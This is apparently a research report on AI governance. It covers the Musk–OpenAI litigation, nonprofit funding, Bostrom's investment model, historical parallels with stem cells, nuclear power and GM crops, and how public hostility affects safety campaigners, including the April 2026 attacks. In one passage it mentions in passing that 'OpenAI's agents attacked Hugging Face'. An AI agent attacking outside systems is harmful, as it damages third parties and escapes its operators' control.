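The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on their form, which was about timing. Another donor could make the same argument against another lab, but would need to act sooner.

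The May verdict ended only the charity-law part of the case. Musk and xAI still had claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, and OpenAI had counterclaims against Musk and xAI. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the judge doubted the competition claims because AI companies compete so fiercely, and she sent the whole dispute to mediation in July. In mid-August Musk was still waiting for a ruling that would let him appeal the May decision early.

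### Could pressure move money to nonprofits?

The attorneys general may have secured tens of billions of dollars more for OpenAI's nonprofit. In January 2025, the nonprofit was reportedly going to receive a stake worth about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. It ended up with 26%, worth $130 billion at the final valuation of about $500 billion. Much of the increase came from OpenAI's rising value, but at the final valuation the earlier percentages would have been worth only $45 billion to $95 billion. The better terms were worth the difference, between $35 billion and $85 billion.

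Not all of that gain is due to the attorneys general. Jennings hired financial advisers to check that the nonprofit got a fair deal, but Musk's offer had also made a $30 billion valuation hard to defend. The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because the nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps, and nobody outside OpenAI can value those profits. The foundation can spend its new wealth on medical research or job training, which wouldn't help another nonprofit build a competing model.

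Donations alone can't close the gap. The $1.85 billion that the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026 is less than 4% of Anthropic's average yearly cloud bill, and most of it pays for work other than building large models. Governments have more money, and voters could press them to fund the networks that Stanford HAI's directors want, in which university research centres would share computing power, data and staff. But matching Anthropic's cloud bill alone would take more than five times the entire budget of the National Science Foundation.

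Public pressure that slows companies down would narrow the gap without giving nonprofits more money. It could even hurt nonprofits, since the largest companies can outbid smaller labs when computing power is scarce.

Many nonprofits have stopped trying to compete on size. Ai2 still releases open models, but it also makes tools that detect illegal fishing and track wildlife. EleutherAI studies how models reach decisions and maintains data that other researchers use. Mike Kubzansky, who runs the Omidyar Network, wants donors to pay for the "seat belts and catalytic converters" of AI, such as ways to audit models and detect deepfakes. Public concern is more likely to raise enough money for this kind of work, where a few million dollars can make a real difference.

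### Does it matter whether a nonprofit is in charge?

Supporters of nonprofit control think a lab's owners will eventually want something that is bad for everyone else. A company that delays a release may lose customers to a competitor, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares in it. A nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to those people, and an attorney general can sue them if they neglect it. OpenAI's charter also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI and to help it instead, which few shareholders would welcome. The 2025 terms kept this promise as a principle, but OpenAI left it out of the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

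Biderman makes a different argument for nonprofits. She wants some experts to have no financial interest in whether AI sells, and she doesn't think the people who develop a model should decide who may study it. For this, nonprofits need enough access and money to check the leading labs' claims, but they don't need to lead the field themselves.

Some people who worried about AI thought early on that a nonprofit lab could make things worse. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 LessWrong post, argues that donors who wanted safer AI had funded a race. According to the post, DeepMind, a commercial lab in London, had been comfortably ahead and could have slowed down to check its work near the end. OpenAI gave it a close competitor and made it easier for others to join in by publishing its research. The post also warns that OpenAI's research might be irrelevant to superintelligence, a possibility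 it calls more likely, and would then still draw money and talented people away from safety research.

Later events fit the warning about a race better. OpenAI's charitable mission helped it hire researchers who might otherwise have stayed at Google, and the company they built released ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so the original donations helped create two of the leading commercial labs. The $137 million was too little to buy much computing power, but it paid for a team and a reputation that later attracted billions of dollars.

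As with Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, though, the same thing might have happened without the donations. Google owned DeepMind and had its own shareholders, so it might not have used its lead to be careful. Other companies also had the researchers and money to start a race, perhaps a few years later. OpenAI's donors probably sped things up, but nobody can say by how much.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that ordinary corporations develop AGI, people and governments worldwide buy their shares, and the host government set safety rules and have the power to block dangerous products. He doubts that a new kind of institution is the best way to govern AGI, and thinks property rights are more likely to survive a crisis than rules invented for the occasion. Rival countries would also have less reason to race against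 a company they partly owned.

Bostrom supports his case with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. Widely held companies would therefore spread the gains a little more evenly than a national project.

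We can learn little about nonprofits from that comparison, because a charity that really served all of humanity would be more equal than either. Bostrom responds to idealistic alternatives by arguing that the people who now hold power and money may refuse to support them. OpenAI's history supports his point about money, since its donors gave about a quarter of the expected $1 billion and its investors put in many times more.

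Bostrom admits that poor people would have very little influence as shareholders, though he suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them. Even then, owning shares doesn't always bring influence. The Omidyar Network bought a stake in Anthropic to hold it to its ethical commitments, but Anthropic's founders control just over half of the votes on ordinary matters. Bostrom's model also relies on a government willing to set strict rules, and the public would have to get those rules through elections, where it has had limited success so far.

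The two sides are closer than they first appear. Bostrom would like nonprofits that serve humanity to own a significant part of any AGI company, and the OpenAI Foundation now owns about a quarter of OpenAI. The foundation can also halt a release, a power beyond any that ordinary shareholders have. That power could test both views if OpenAI ever wants to sell a model that the foundation's safety committee thinks is dangerous.

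## What did public opinion do to the funding and pace of other disputed technologies?

Public hostility to AI is too recent for anyone to know how it will end. Embryonic stem cells, nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops met strong objections decades ago, so we can see what happened to their funding and progress. American stem cell researchers lost access to some federal money and replaced much of it from other sources. American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors while supporters of nuclear power still outnumbered opponents. Europe kept GM crops out of nearly all its fields, while American farmers planted them on a huge scale even though many Americans were also uneasy about them.

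### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's 200 or so cell types. A laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Isolating them destroys an embryo, and many religious Americans consider this the killing of a human being.

President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in August 2001, although 52% of Americans told Gallup in 2002 that medical research on these cells was morally acceptable. He was probably responding to a minority that cared a great deal about the issue.

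Bush's policy let federal grants pay for research on cell lines (stocks of cells that keep renewing themselves) only if the lines already existed. States, companies and donors could fund whatever they liked. Science 2.0's *The academic biomedical workforce is aging and it will affect academic funding*, an opinion article, criticizes Bush's opponents for calling this a ban when no earlier president had funded such research at all. But scientists had expected more because the government had invited grant proposals under President Clinton. Bush put those proposals on hold.

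Many of the approved stem cell lines were also contaminated with mouse cells, which made them a poor basis for treatments. Researchers who wanted to use newer lines needed private money and a separate laboratory. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his work in the field because of the time and resources this took, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

Harvard and other leading universities raised money from philanthropists, and several institutions received pledges of more than $10 million each. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimate in *Growing Stem Cells* that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the decision.

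In 2004, 59% of California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research. No state paid for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005. By 2007 the states were providing $250 million a year, according to *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015). The federal government spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2008. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that the federal limit on funding increased total funding by provoking others to give. That could be true, but nobody knows how much the government would have spent without the limit.

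The effect on pace is easier to measure. Furman and colleagues took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and tracked how often later research cited them. They did the same for papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Americans had pioneered both fields in the same year, but the policy didn't affect RNA interference. Anything that changed both fields equally, such as the growth of science in Asia, should therefore not affect the comparison.

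Furman and colleagues estimated that American stem cell research fell 35% to 40% below where it would otherwise have been. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, and those with foreign partners also did better than those without. Less prestigious universities had fewer rich donors to turn to.

Vakili and colleagues counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found that the 2001 limits on federal funding had no significant overall effect on American research. American authors accounted for 34% of the papers, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference, a field the limits did not cover.

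That comparison may hide a modest loss. Ten countries with restrictive laws or customs, including Germany and Japan, produced 11% of the stem cell papers but 25% of those on RNA interference. Other countries had to gain the share they lost, yet the American share didn't rise. Without the restrictive countries, the United States produced about 39% of the stem cell papers and 48% of those on RNA interference. The gap almost disappears in a comparison with other kinds of stem cell research, where the American share by the same measure was 40%. The United States probably lost some of its share to permissive countries like Israel and Singapore, but far less than the restrictive countries did.

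Research also moved within the United States. The number of papers rose quickly in states that began funding the research early and fell in states that never did. California came to produce 30% of the papers and Massachusetts 12%. Both already had strong universities, so some of this would have happened anyway, but Vakili and colleagues found that the groups of states had followed similar trends until about 2007.

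### Nuclear power before Three Mile Island

The timing of American nuclear power's decline doesn't support the common view that the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused it. A reactor there partly melted down in March 1979. The table combines reactor figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* with polls from HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* and Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*.

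| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Opinion on building more plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | – |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | – |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | – |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 48% for, 31% against |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | – |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | About two to one in favour |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | Lead of 26 points cut to 1, then a partial recovery |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 12-point lead in January |

Orders for nuclear plants fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975, when the public still favoured new plants. Economic pressures on utilities explain the fall better than public opinion does. After the 1973 oil crisis, electricity demand grew more slowly and borrowing became more expensive. Reactors were also getting more expensive. Van Doren's *Nuclear Power* summarises research that found costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, although experience usually makes a technology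 cheaper.

A few determined opponents near a site can delay a nuclear plant that most of the country wants, so national polls may have been the wrong measure of how public opinion affected nuclear power. By October 1978, 56% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% supported one. California's Diablo Canyon plant opened about a decade late after protests, lawsuits and interventions by state agencies. The state also banned new plants. Only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so California justified its ban by the cost of storing waste.

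Delay is expensive even if nothing else changes, because a utility pays interest for years before it sells any electricity. Suppose it spends the same amount at the end of each year for L years and borrows at an interest rate of r. By the time the plant opens, the total cost as a multiple of the construction cost is:

M = ((1 + r)^L − 1) / (r × L)

At 10% interest, M, the ratio of total cost to construction cost before interest, is 1.29 for a plant that takes six years to build and 1.78 for one that takes twelve. The longer wait raises the total by 39% even if the labor and materials stay the same. By delaying construction, public opposition may therefore have caused some of the rising costs that seem to be an alternative explanation.

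*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson, 2019) tested whether public opposition raised construction costs by comparing American plants begun in the 1960s and 1970s. Nuclear plants cost more in states with more environmentalist politics, but coal plants didn't. Local wages and land prices probably don't fully explain the difference, because they affect both kinds of plant. But Benson had no direct measure of opposition and calls the evidence suggestive.

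Safety rules are harder to attribute to public opinion. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster technological progress, blames tighter regulation for much of the increase in nuclear plant costs. It cites a study in which 72% of the increase for a sample of plants built between 1976 and 1988 came from indirect costs, such as engineers and managers. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* reports that the same research found changes to safety rules could explain only some of the excess. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* adds that the effects of poor management and design decisions are difficult to separate from those of regulation, and that some rules followed accidents, such as a 1975 fire at a plant in Alabama. Regulators might have introduced those rules even if the public had paid no attention.

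### Nuclear power after the accidents

The Three Mile Island accident reduced public support for nuclear power less than its reputation suggests. Nine months later, supporters of building more plants still led opponents by 12 points, about half their lead before the accident. Poll answers also depended heavily on how pollsters referred to safety. Between 67% and 75% of respondents approved of a temporary moratorium until safety questions had been answered, but no more than 26% would have disapproved of new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards.

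No utility ordered a reactor between 1979 and 2003, but the industry had received only two orders in 1978, so there were few left for the Three Mile Island accident to prevent. The accident may have done more harm to reactors already on order. Utilities cancelled 71 of these from 1979 onwards, compared with 53 before. Even so, the number of working reactors rose from 70 at the end of 1978 to 112 in 1990, because utilities kept finishing old projects. Electricity from nuclear power more than doubled over the same period, even though new orders had stopped.

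The 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union had a more lasting effect on public opinion. Rosa, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, describes Americans as ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed after Chernobyl. In March 1999, 60% opposed building more nuclear plants and 26% were in favour.

In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), Makarin, Qian and Wang find that the number of nuclear plants grew much more slowly after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. They argue that the fossil fuel industry took advantage of public fear. In the United States, the industry's campaign donations rose and became associated with votes against nuclear power, a link that hadn't existed before the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power.

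This is good evidence that an interest group can use public fear, but weaker evidence that Chernobyl stopped American construction. The draft seems to count plants rather than orders, and American orders had stopped eight years before the disaster, so the number of plants would have levelled off anyway. Lund University reports another explanation for the worldwide slowdown, which is that by the 1990s hardly any large, rich countries with fast-growing electricity demand were left to adopt nuclear power.

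The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan affected nuclear power very differently from one country to another. Germany closed half its nuclear plants soon afterwards and the rest by 2023. That is the clearest case of a government acting on public fear, although Germany had already planned to give up nuclear power and had only recently postponed the date. Worldwide, more than sixty reactors were under construction after the accident, according to *The Nuclear Renaissance* (2020). Makarin and colleagues give a later count of 51, only five of them in the United States or Western and Central Europe.

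After the Fukushima accident, American support for nuclear energy at first fell only slightly, from a record 62% in 2010 to 57% in 2012. It then fell to 49% in 2019, according to Gallup, and Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports that it recovered to 61% in 2025. The fall after 2012 may have had little to do with Fukushima, because Americans tend to favor nuclear energy more when oil is expensive, according to The Washington Times (2023).

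Reactor orders did not follow these ups and downs in public approval. Two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a pair of half-built reactors in 2017 because of delays and cost overruns. Another pair in Georgia survived with federal financial help, though their estimated cost had risen from $14 billion to $23 billion by then.

Local opposition has also persisted even as national opinion improved. Gallup (2026) found that 53% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area in March 2026, down from 63% in 2001. Japan dealt with local opposition for decades by paying local governments, fishermen and farmers near its plants. Benson cites research that attributes Japan's cheaper and faster construction partly to those payments.

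### Genetically modified crops

Scientists change the genes of GM crops in a laboratory, often so that the crops can resist insects or survive weedkiller. American farmers began planting these crops on a large scale in 1996, and GM varieties now cover more than 90% of the country's maize, soya and cotton fields. European Union farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

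Europeans and Americans differ less in their opinions of GM food than in how much of it they grow. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one. In a 2014 Pew survey, 57% of American adults said GM foods were generally unsafe to eat, and 37% said they were safe.

Europeans had more ways to act on their doubts than Americans did. British supermarkets had sold a labelled GM tomato paste successfully since 1996, but in 1999 they removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products as press coverage turned hostile. European governments approved no new GM products between 1998 and 2004. A 2015 law let each country ban cultivation on its territory, and more than half did. American regulators mostly applied existing laws, and food companies didn't have to label GM ingredients nationwide until 2022. Much of the American GM harvest went to animals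 or fuel, so shoppers who distrusted GM crops had little chance to refuse them.

GM research in Europe declined quickly. In a 2003 survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about six in ten companies said they had cancelled GM projects in the previous four years. Applications for field trials had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998, while the United States was approving roughly a thousand trials a year. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, saying that European consumers, farmers and politicians didn't accept the technology. The following year, Monsanto withdrew most of its applications to grow new GM crops in Europe.

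Public funding continued, but it shifted toward safety research. Between 2001 and 2010 the European Union spent about €200 million studying the safety of GM organisms. Many of the scientists it funded found no greater risk than with conventional plant breeding, but few governments changed their position. Public concern can therefore bring money to safety research that still fails to reassure people.

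Europe and the United States diverged on GM crops for reasons besides public opinion. Britain's "mad cow disease" scandal had damaged trust in food regulators just before GM foods arrived. American farmers also had more to gain, because they had larger fields and worse problems with some of the pests that the first GM crops resisted. Europe's resistance didn't stop Brazil and Argentina from adopting the technology on a large scale, and European farmers feed their animals imported GM soya.

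### Did regulation favour large companies?

Some opponents of strict GM rules say campaigners ended up helping the companies they disliked. A safety test costs about the same whether a crop will cover ten million hectares or ten thousand. Monsanto could spread the cost over huge sales of maize seed, but a university with a disease-resistant vegetable could not.

The costs are large enough to make this plausible. In a 2007 study, the economist Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues estimated that regulatory approval for a new type of GM maize cost roughly $6 million to $15 million. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the regulatory cost of a GM trait at $35 million, about a quarter of the full cost of bringing one to market. The firm was working for an industry group and surveyed only the largest companies, so its figure may be high for a simpler project. Most university departments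 would be unable to afford either sum.

The crops that reached the market also fit the argument, since nearly all of them are varieties of a few major crops from large companies. The best-known public project, Golden Rice, contains added beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors announced it in 2000, but no country approved it for farmers to grow until the Philippines did in 2021, and a court there blocked it in 2024. Regulation doesn't explain the whole delay, because the first version contained too little beta-carotene and breeders then needed years to get good yields.

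Public researchers have won approval for a genetically modified crop at least once. Scientists at Cornell University and the University of Hawaii developed a papaya that resists a virus, and farmers began planting it in 1998, when the virus was destroying Hawaii's crop. A small public team could win approval for a simple product that farmers urgently needed. Large companies also had patents, seed businesses and money for takeovers, so the industry would probably have become concentrated even under lighter rules.

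AI rules could favour large companies, as GM rules may have done, but only if they applied equally to every developer. If each developer had to pay $35 million before releasing a model, that would be about 0.07% of the average annual cost of Anthropic's cloud agreements, but more than eleven times EleutherAI's annual budget. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers, as California did when it aimed its main duties at the largest companies.

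### How far do these cases apply to AI?

Data centres, like nuclear plants, need a physical site that neighbours can oppose, but they are much less vulnerable to delay. By the formula for interest costs, an extra year adds about 5% to the cost of a two-year project at 10% interest. The developer also loses a year of revenue, but it can often use another site, because computing can be done further from its users than electricity can be generated. Opponents would have to win in many places at once to do what they did to individual reactors.

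AI is also a product in daily use, which human embryonic stem cells were not in 2001. Europe could reject GM crops with little disruption because its farmers had hardly started growing them. Taking chatbots away from the half of American adults who already use them would be much harder. But daily use may protect existing products more than new ones. The United States kept its old reactors running for decades without ordering replacements. Governments could likewise leave today's chatbots available while delaying more powerful models, since few users would notice the loss of a model they had never tried.

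Military value makes AI harder to stop than stem cells or crops, which governments could restrict without worrying much that an enemy would get ahead. Nuclear technology had both civilian and military uses, and opposition affected them differently. The world's stockpile of nuclear weapons kept growing until the mid-1980s despite decades of protest, and the US Navy kept building submarine reactors after utilities had stopped ordering reactors for power plants. A government that gave in to voters over commercial chatbots might still fund military AI, which uses many of the same chips and researchers.

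AI differs most from stem cell research in the amount of private capital behind it. A few hundred million dollars a year from states and donors was enough to keep American stem cell research competitive, because the federal government had never spent much more than that. Companies pay for most AI development, so a similar limit on federal funding would mainly hurt universities. The stem cell case suggests that Stanford and MIT would replace the money sooner than less famous universities.

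Private money didn't protect the nuclear industry. Large, well-funded utilities stopped ordering reactors when they no longer expected them to be profitable. AI companies could likewise stop building data centres if delays and higher costs made them a bad investment, even if most people still liked the companies' products.

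## Does public hostility to AI help or hurt safety-focused organisations?

Public hostility to AI seems to help safety campaigners recruit, but it has had little visible effect on safety research. Anthropic, which presents itself as a careful company, gained customers when people were angry with OpenAI, but its data centres face the same opposition as other companies'. Public approval has drawbacks too, since people who are happy with AI have less reason to worry about its safety. The table lists the likely effects, most of them inferred from a few examples.

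| Organisation | If the public is hostile to AI | If the public approves of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy groups | More volunteers and political attention, but allies they can't control | Fewer recruits and less pressure on politicians |
| Research nonprofits | Some recruits, but a risk that people take them for campaigners | Easier grants and hiring, but less urgency |
| Companies with a careful image | Customers and staff from less trusted rivals, but trouble getting permits | Easier sales and permits, but less reward for being careful |

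### Do people agree with warnings about AI?

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and asked half of them to rate several statements about AI from −3 to +3. The statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, while one in favour of accelerating AI to gain its benefits, instead of focusing on the risks, averaged −0.3. The researchers expect more than two-thirds of American adults to prefer the statements about risk.

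Some people will agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement in a survey. Respondents also gave an average of 1.0 to a statement that put problems such as bias ahead of more speculative dangers. Those who agreed with it were also more likely to agree that AI is dangerous, although the two statements are in tension. The low score for acceleration is harder to explain by this tendency to agree, because respondents rated it in the same format.

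People can agree with a warning without worrying much about it. In the same survey, 56% said they worried about AI's effects only a little or not at all. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk (the danger that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control away from people) came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

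Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophes, but no less concerned about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation.

British opinion also favours strict rules. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, while only 15% think there is enough regulation now. The forum is a website for followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff.

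These surveys measure support for ideas, and nobody seems to have published one on how the public sees the safety groups. Akshyae Singh, who runs a programme for people who make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that most people's response is "Who are you guys?" If he is right, the groups have little reputation to lose, but a scandal could be the first thing most people hear about them.

### Why some campaigners want to join the backlash

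In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and undergo yearly outside audits. Leading AI companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the companies will fight even modest rules, so safety advocates gain nothing by limiting their demands. It urges them to go to town halls, unions and churches and build a coalition around the fear that a few companies are becoming too powerful.

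The veto only partly supports this argument. California passed a weaker law, SB 53, a year later without a mass movement behind it, so quiet lobbying can still achieve something. But campaigners who want more than disclosure have reason to try another approach.

Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have more power over AI companies than researchers do. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, expects Congress to address AI whether or not safety advocates take part. He thinks that if safety advocates stay out, other organised groups will decide what the laws contain.

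*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* similarly argues that a populist movement is coming anyway and that a broad coalition requires "ideological discomfort". Its example is the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who it says worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. The example is also a warning, because in 2021 Amnesty International stopped calling Navalny a prisoner of conscience for a few months over his past nationalist remarks.

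The best evidence that campaigners benefit comes from PauseAI, a group that wants to pause development of the most powerful models. Its volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone, and 681 people signed up that week, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, which reprints a Guardian report. Dislike of AI was already common before the summer, so alarming news probably brought in more of these volunteers than general hostility did.

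Local issues can attract more people than calls to pause AI development. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a countryside charity that opposes some planned Scottish data centres, has gone from 400 to 4,000 listed supporters. Safety protests are still smaller. About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026, and Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports about 400 at a San Francisco march in July.

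### Would a popular movement ask for the right things?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a popular movement would do more harm than good. He thinks safety advocates already have genuine public support and respected experts, and that they could lose both by building a movement.

Leicht says that members of a movement commit to particular demands, but useful AI policy changes with the technology. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would be unworkable today. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because anyone could see whether fewer people died. A fall in the risk of extinction isn't visible in this way, so a movement has no agreed way to tell when it should change its demands. Leicht expects more popular causes, such as the environment or dislike of large companies,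 to take over the movement.

How much people's reasons for opposing AI matter to a safety group depends on what the group wants. A resident who blocks a data centre to protect the water supply slows the growth of compute as much as one who blocks it because they fear extinction. But the resident worried about water has no particular reason to care whether outside auditors test a lab's models, and may stop campaigning once the data centre's developer promises to use less water.

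Some hostility to AI could make safety rules less likely. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that many opponents of AI think superintelligence is a story companies tell to make their products sound impressive. People who believe this are unlikely to support rules against a danger they consider imaginary.

Safety groups could correct such mistakes, but *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* warns that people often hear corrections as condescension. It suggests that when someone is wrong about data centres, the groups acknowledge that person's wider complaint that companies ignore local communities. That seems sensible as long as the groups don't repeat false claims to please their allies, because they would lose the expert credibility that Leicht values.

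Safety-focused organisations also face doubts from potential allies. In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Brian Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, urges people who care about AI's present harms to resist the "AI safety" label. He thinks the label could lead to technical audits that leave companies free to keep taking people's data. *We are fighting a shared battle* argues instead that people focused on present harms and people focused on safety face the same powerful companies and should work together.

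Safety advocates also have to overcome their past indifference to other people's concerns. In *AI populism's warning shots*, Jasmine Sun recalls telling people in AI safety in early 2025 that she was interested in AI's effect on jobs. One replied that they didn't worry much about short-term harms. Some safety organisations now want allies in campaigning for a pause, and workers may wonder how long these organisations will stay interested in their concerns.

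The London march in February shows that the two camps can cooperate. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group focused on AI's existing harms, and each supplied about half the marchers, according to PauseAI UK. By October, Pull the Plug was interrupting industry dinners, while PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, was calling direct action "extremely counterproductive". PauseAI had helped Pull the Plug get attention but couldn't control its later tactics.

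Leicht prefers small groups with a narrow cause. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual abuse images of children. A parents' group and a trade union can each press for AI rules without agreeing on everything else, and a mistake by one does less damage to the other. But no such group has much reason to campaign on existential risk, the concern Leicht wants to protect.

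### Would it look fake, partisan or extreme?

Leicht also fears that paid organising would make real public opposition look fake. He thinks the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in 2025 partly because politicians believed voters' anger was genuine. Opponents of regulation can now point to Anthropic's donation to Public First Action and Pull the Plug's anonymous funder from the AI industry.

This accusation is less convincing against opponents of data centres, because donors could not easily have manufactured their victories in local referendums. It could do more harm to groups that demand a pause, because they are small and depend on a few donors.

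Party politics is a danger for all safety-focused organisations. The opponents of the ban on state AI laws included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. If Republicans considered the movement left-wing, it could lose allies like these and the Republican votes it needs in the Senate. Rethink Priorities found that agreement with the statements about risk rose steadily from Republicans to independents to Democrats. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* presents the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition as a model. The post says the coalition includes two unions and the Pitt Democrats, but it mentions no Republican group.

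The gap between the parties is still small, and a coalition could help keep it small by recruiting churches or conservative parents' groups before its cause becomes known as left-wing.

Hostility to AI could also lead some people to support faster development. The same LessWrong reader said most members of a Reddit forum for accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, had joined because uninformed attacks on AI annoyed them. Another user replied that this forum had about 13,000 members, while a general forum about advanced AI had 3.7 million. In the 2026 polls on pace, hardly anyone wanted AI to move faster, so there is no sign of a large public reaction against the hostility.

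Rich donors' reaction to public hostility could do more damage to safety-focused organisations. The super PAC network Leading the Future says it has raised $140 million. Its backers already had financial reasons to oppose regulation, but a hostile public may give them more reason to spend.

### The attacks of April 2026

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, setting a gate on fire but hurting nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. He was carrying a document about AI and "our impending extinction", according to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

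Prosecutors charged the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home with attempted murder. His public defender said he was having a mental health crisis and called the case essentially a property crime, according to Infobae's *El sospechoso del ataque en la casa de Sam Altman* (2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

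Two shootings also took place around the same time. Someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had approved a data centre, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Two days after the fire at Altman's house, police arrested two people over a gunshot nearby. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that police suspected them of firing a gun negligently, so the incident may have had nothing to do with AI.

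Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another group that warns about advanced AI, quickly condemned the violence, according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, but they still faced questions about their own language. A critic in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) said apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. In the same article, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause.

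Safety groups can't always prevent that confusion, because their rules can't stop former members from starting other groups. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI but wanted to use direct action, which it doesn't allow, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). They helped found another group, Stop AI. In November 2025 Kirchner told a friend that it was too late for nonviolence and then disappeared, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place.

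Some established groups have quickly distanced themselves from violent language. The Center for AI Safety hired the campaigner John Sherman to speak to the public but parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race would be to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

Companies' language may contribute to the anger. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something more useful to do than attack an executive. That is plausible, but Moreno-Gama had already found PauseAI's chat group, so access to a peaceful campaign isn't always enough.

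Research on other movements is mixed on how extreme allies affect moderates. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran experiments with 2,772 people, using fictional animal rights and climate groups. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Leicht accepts that this can happen, but only when people can tell the groups apart. He doubts that they can in AI safety, where groups share donors and few outsiders know their names.

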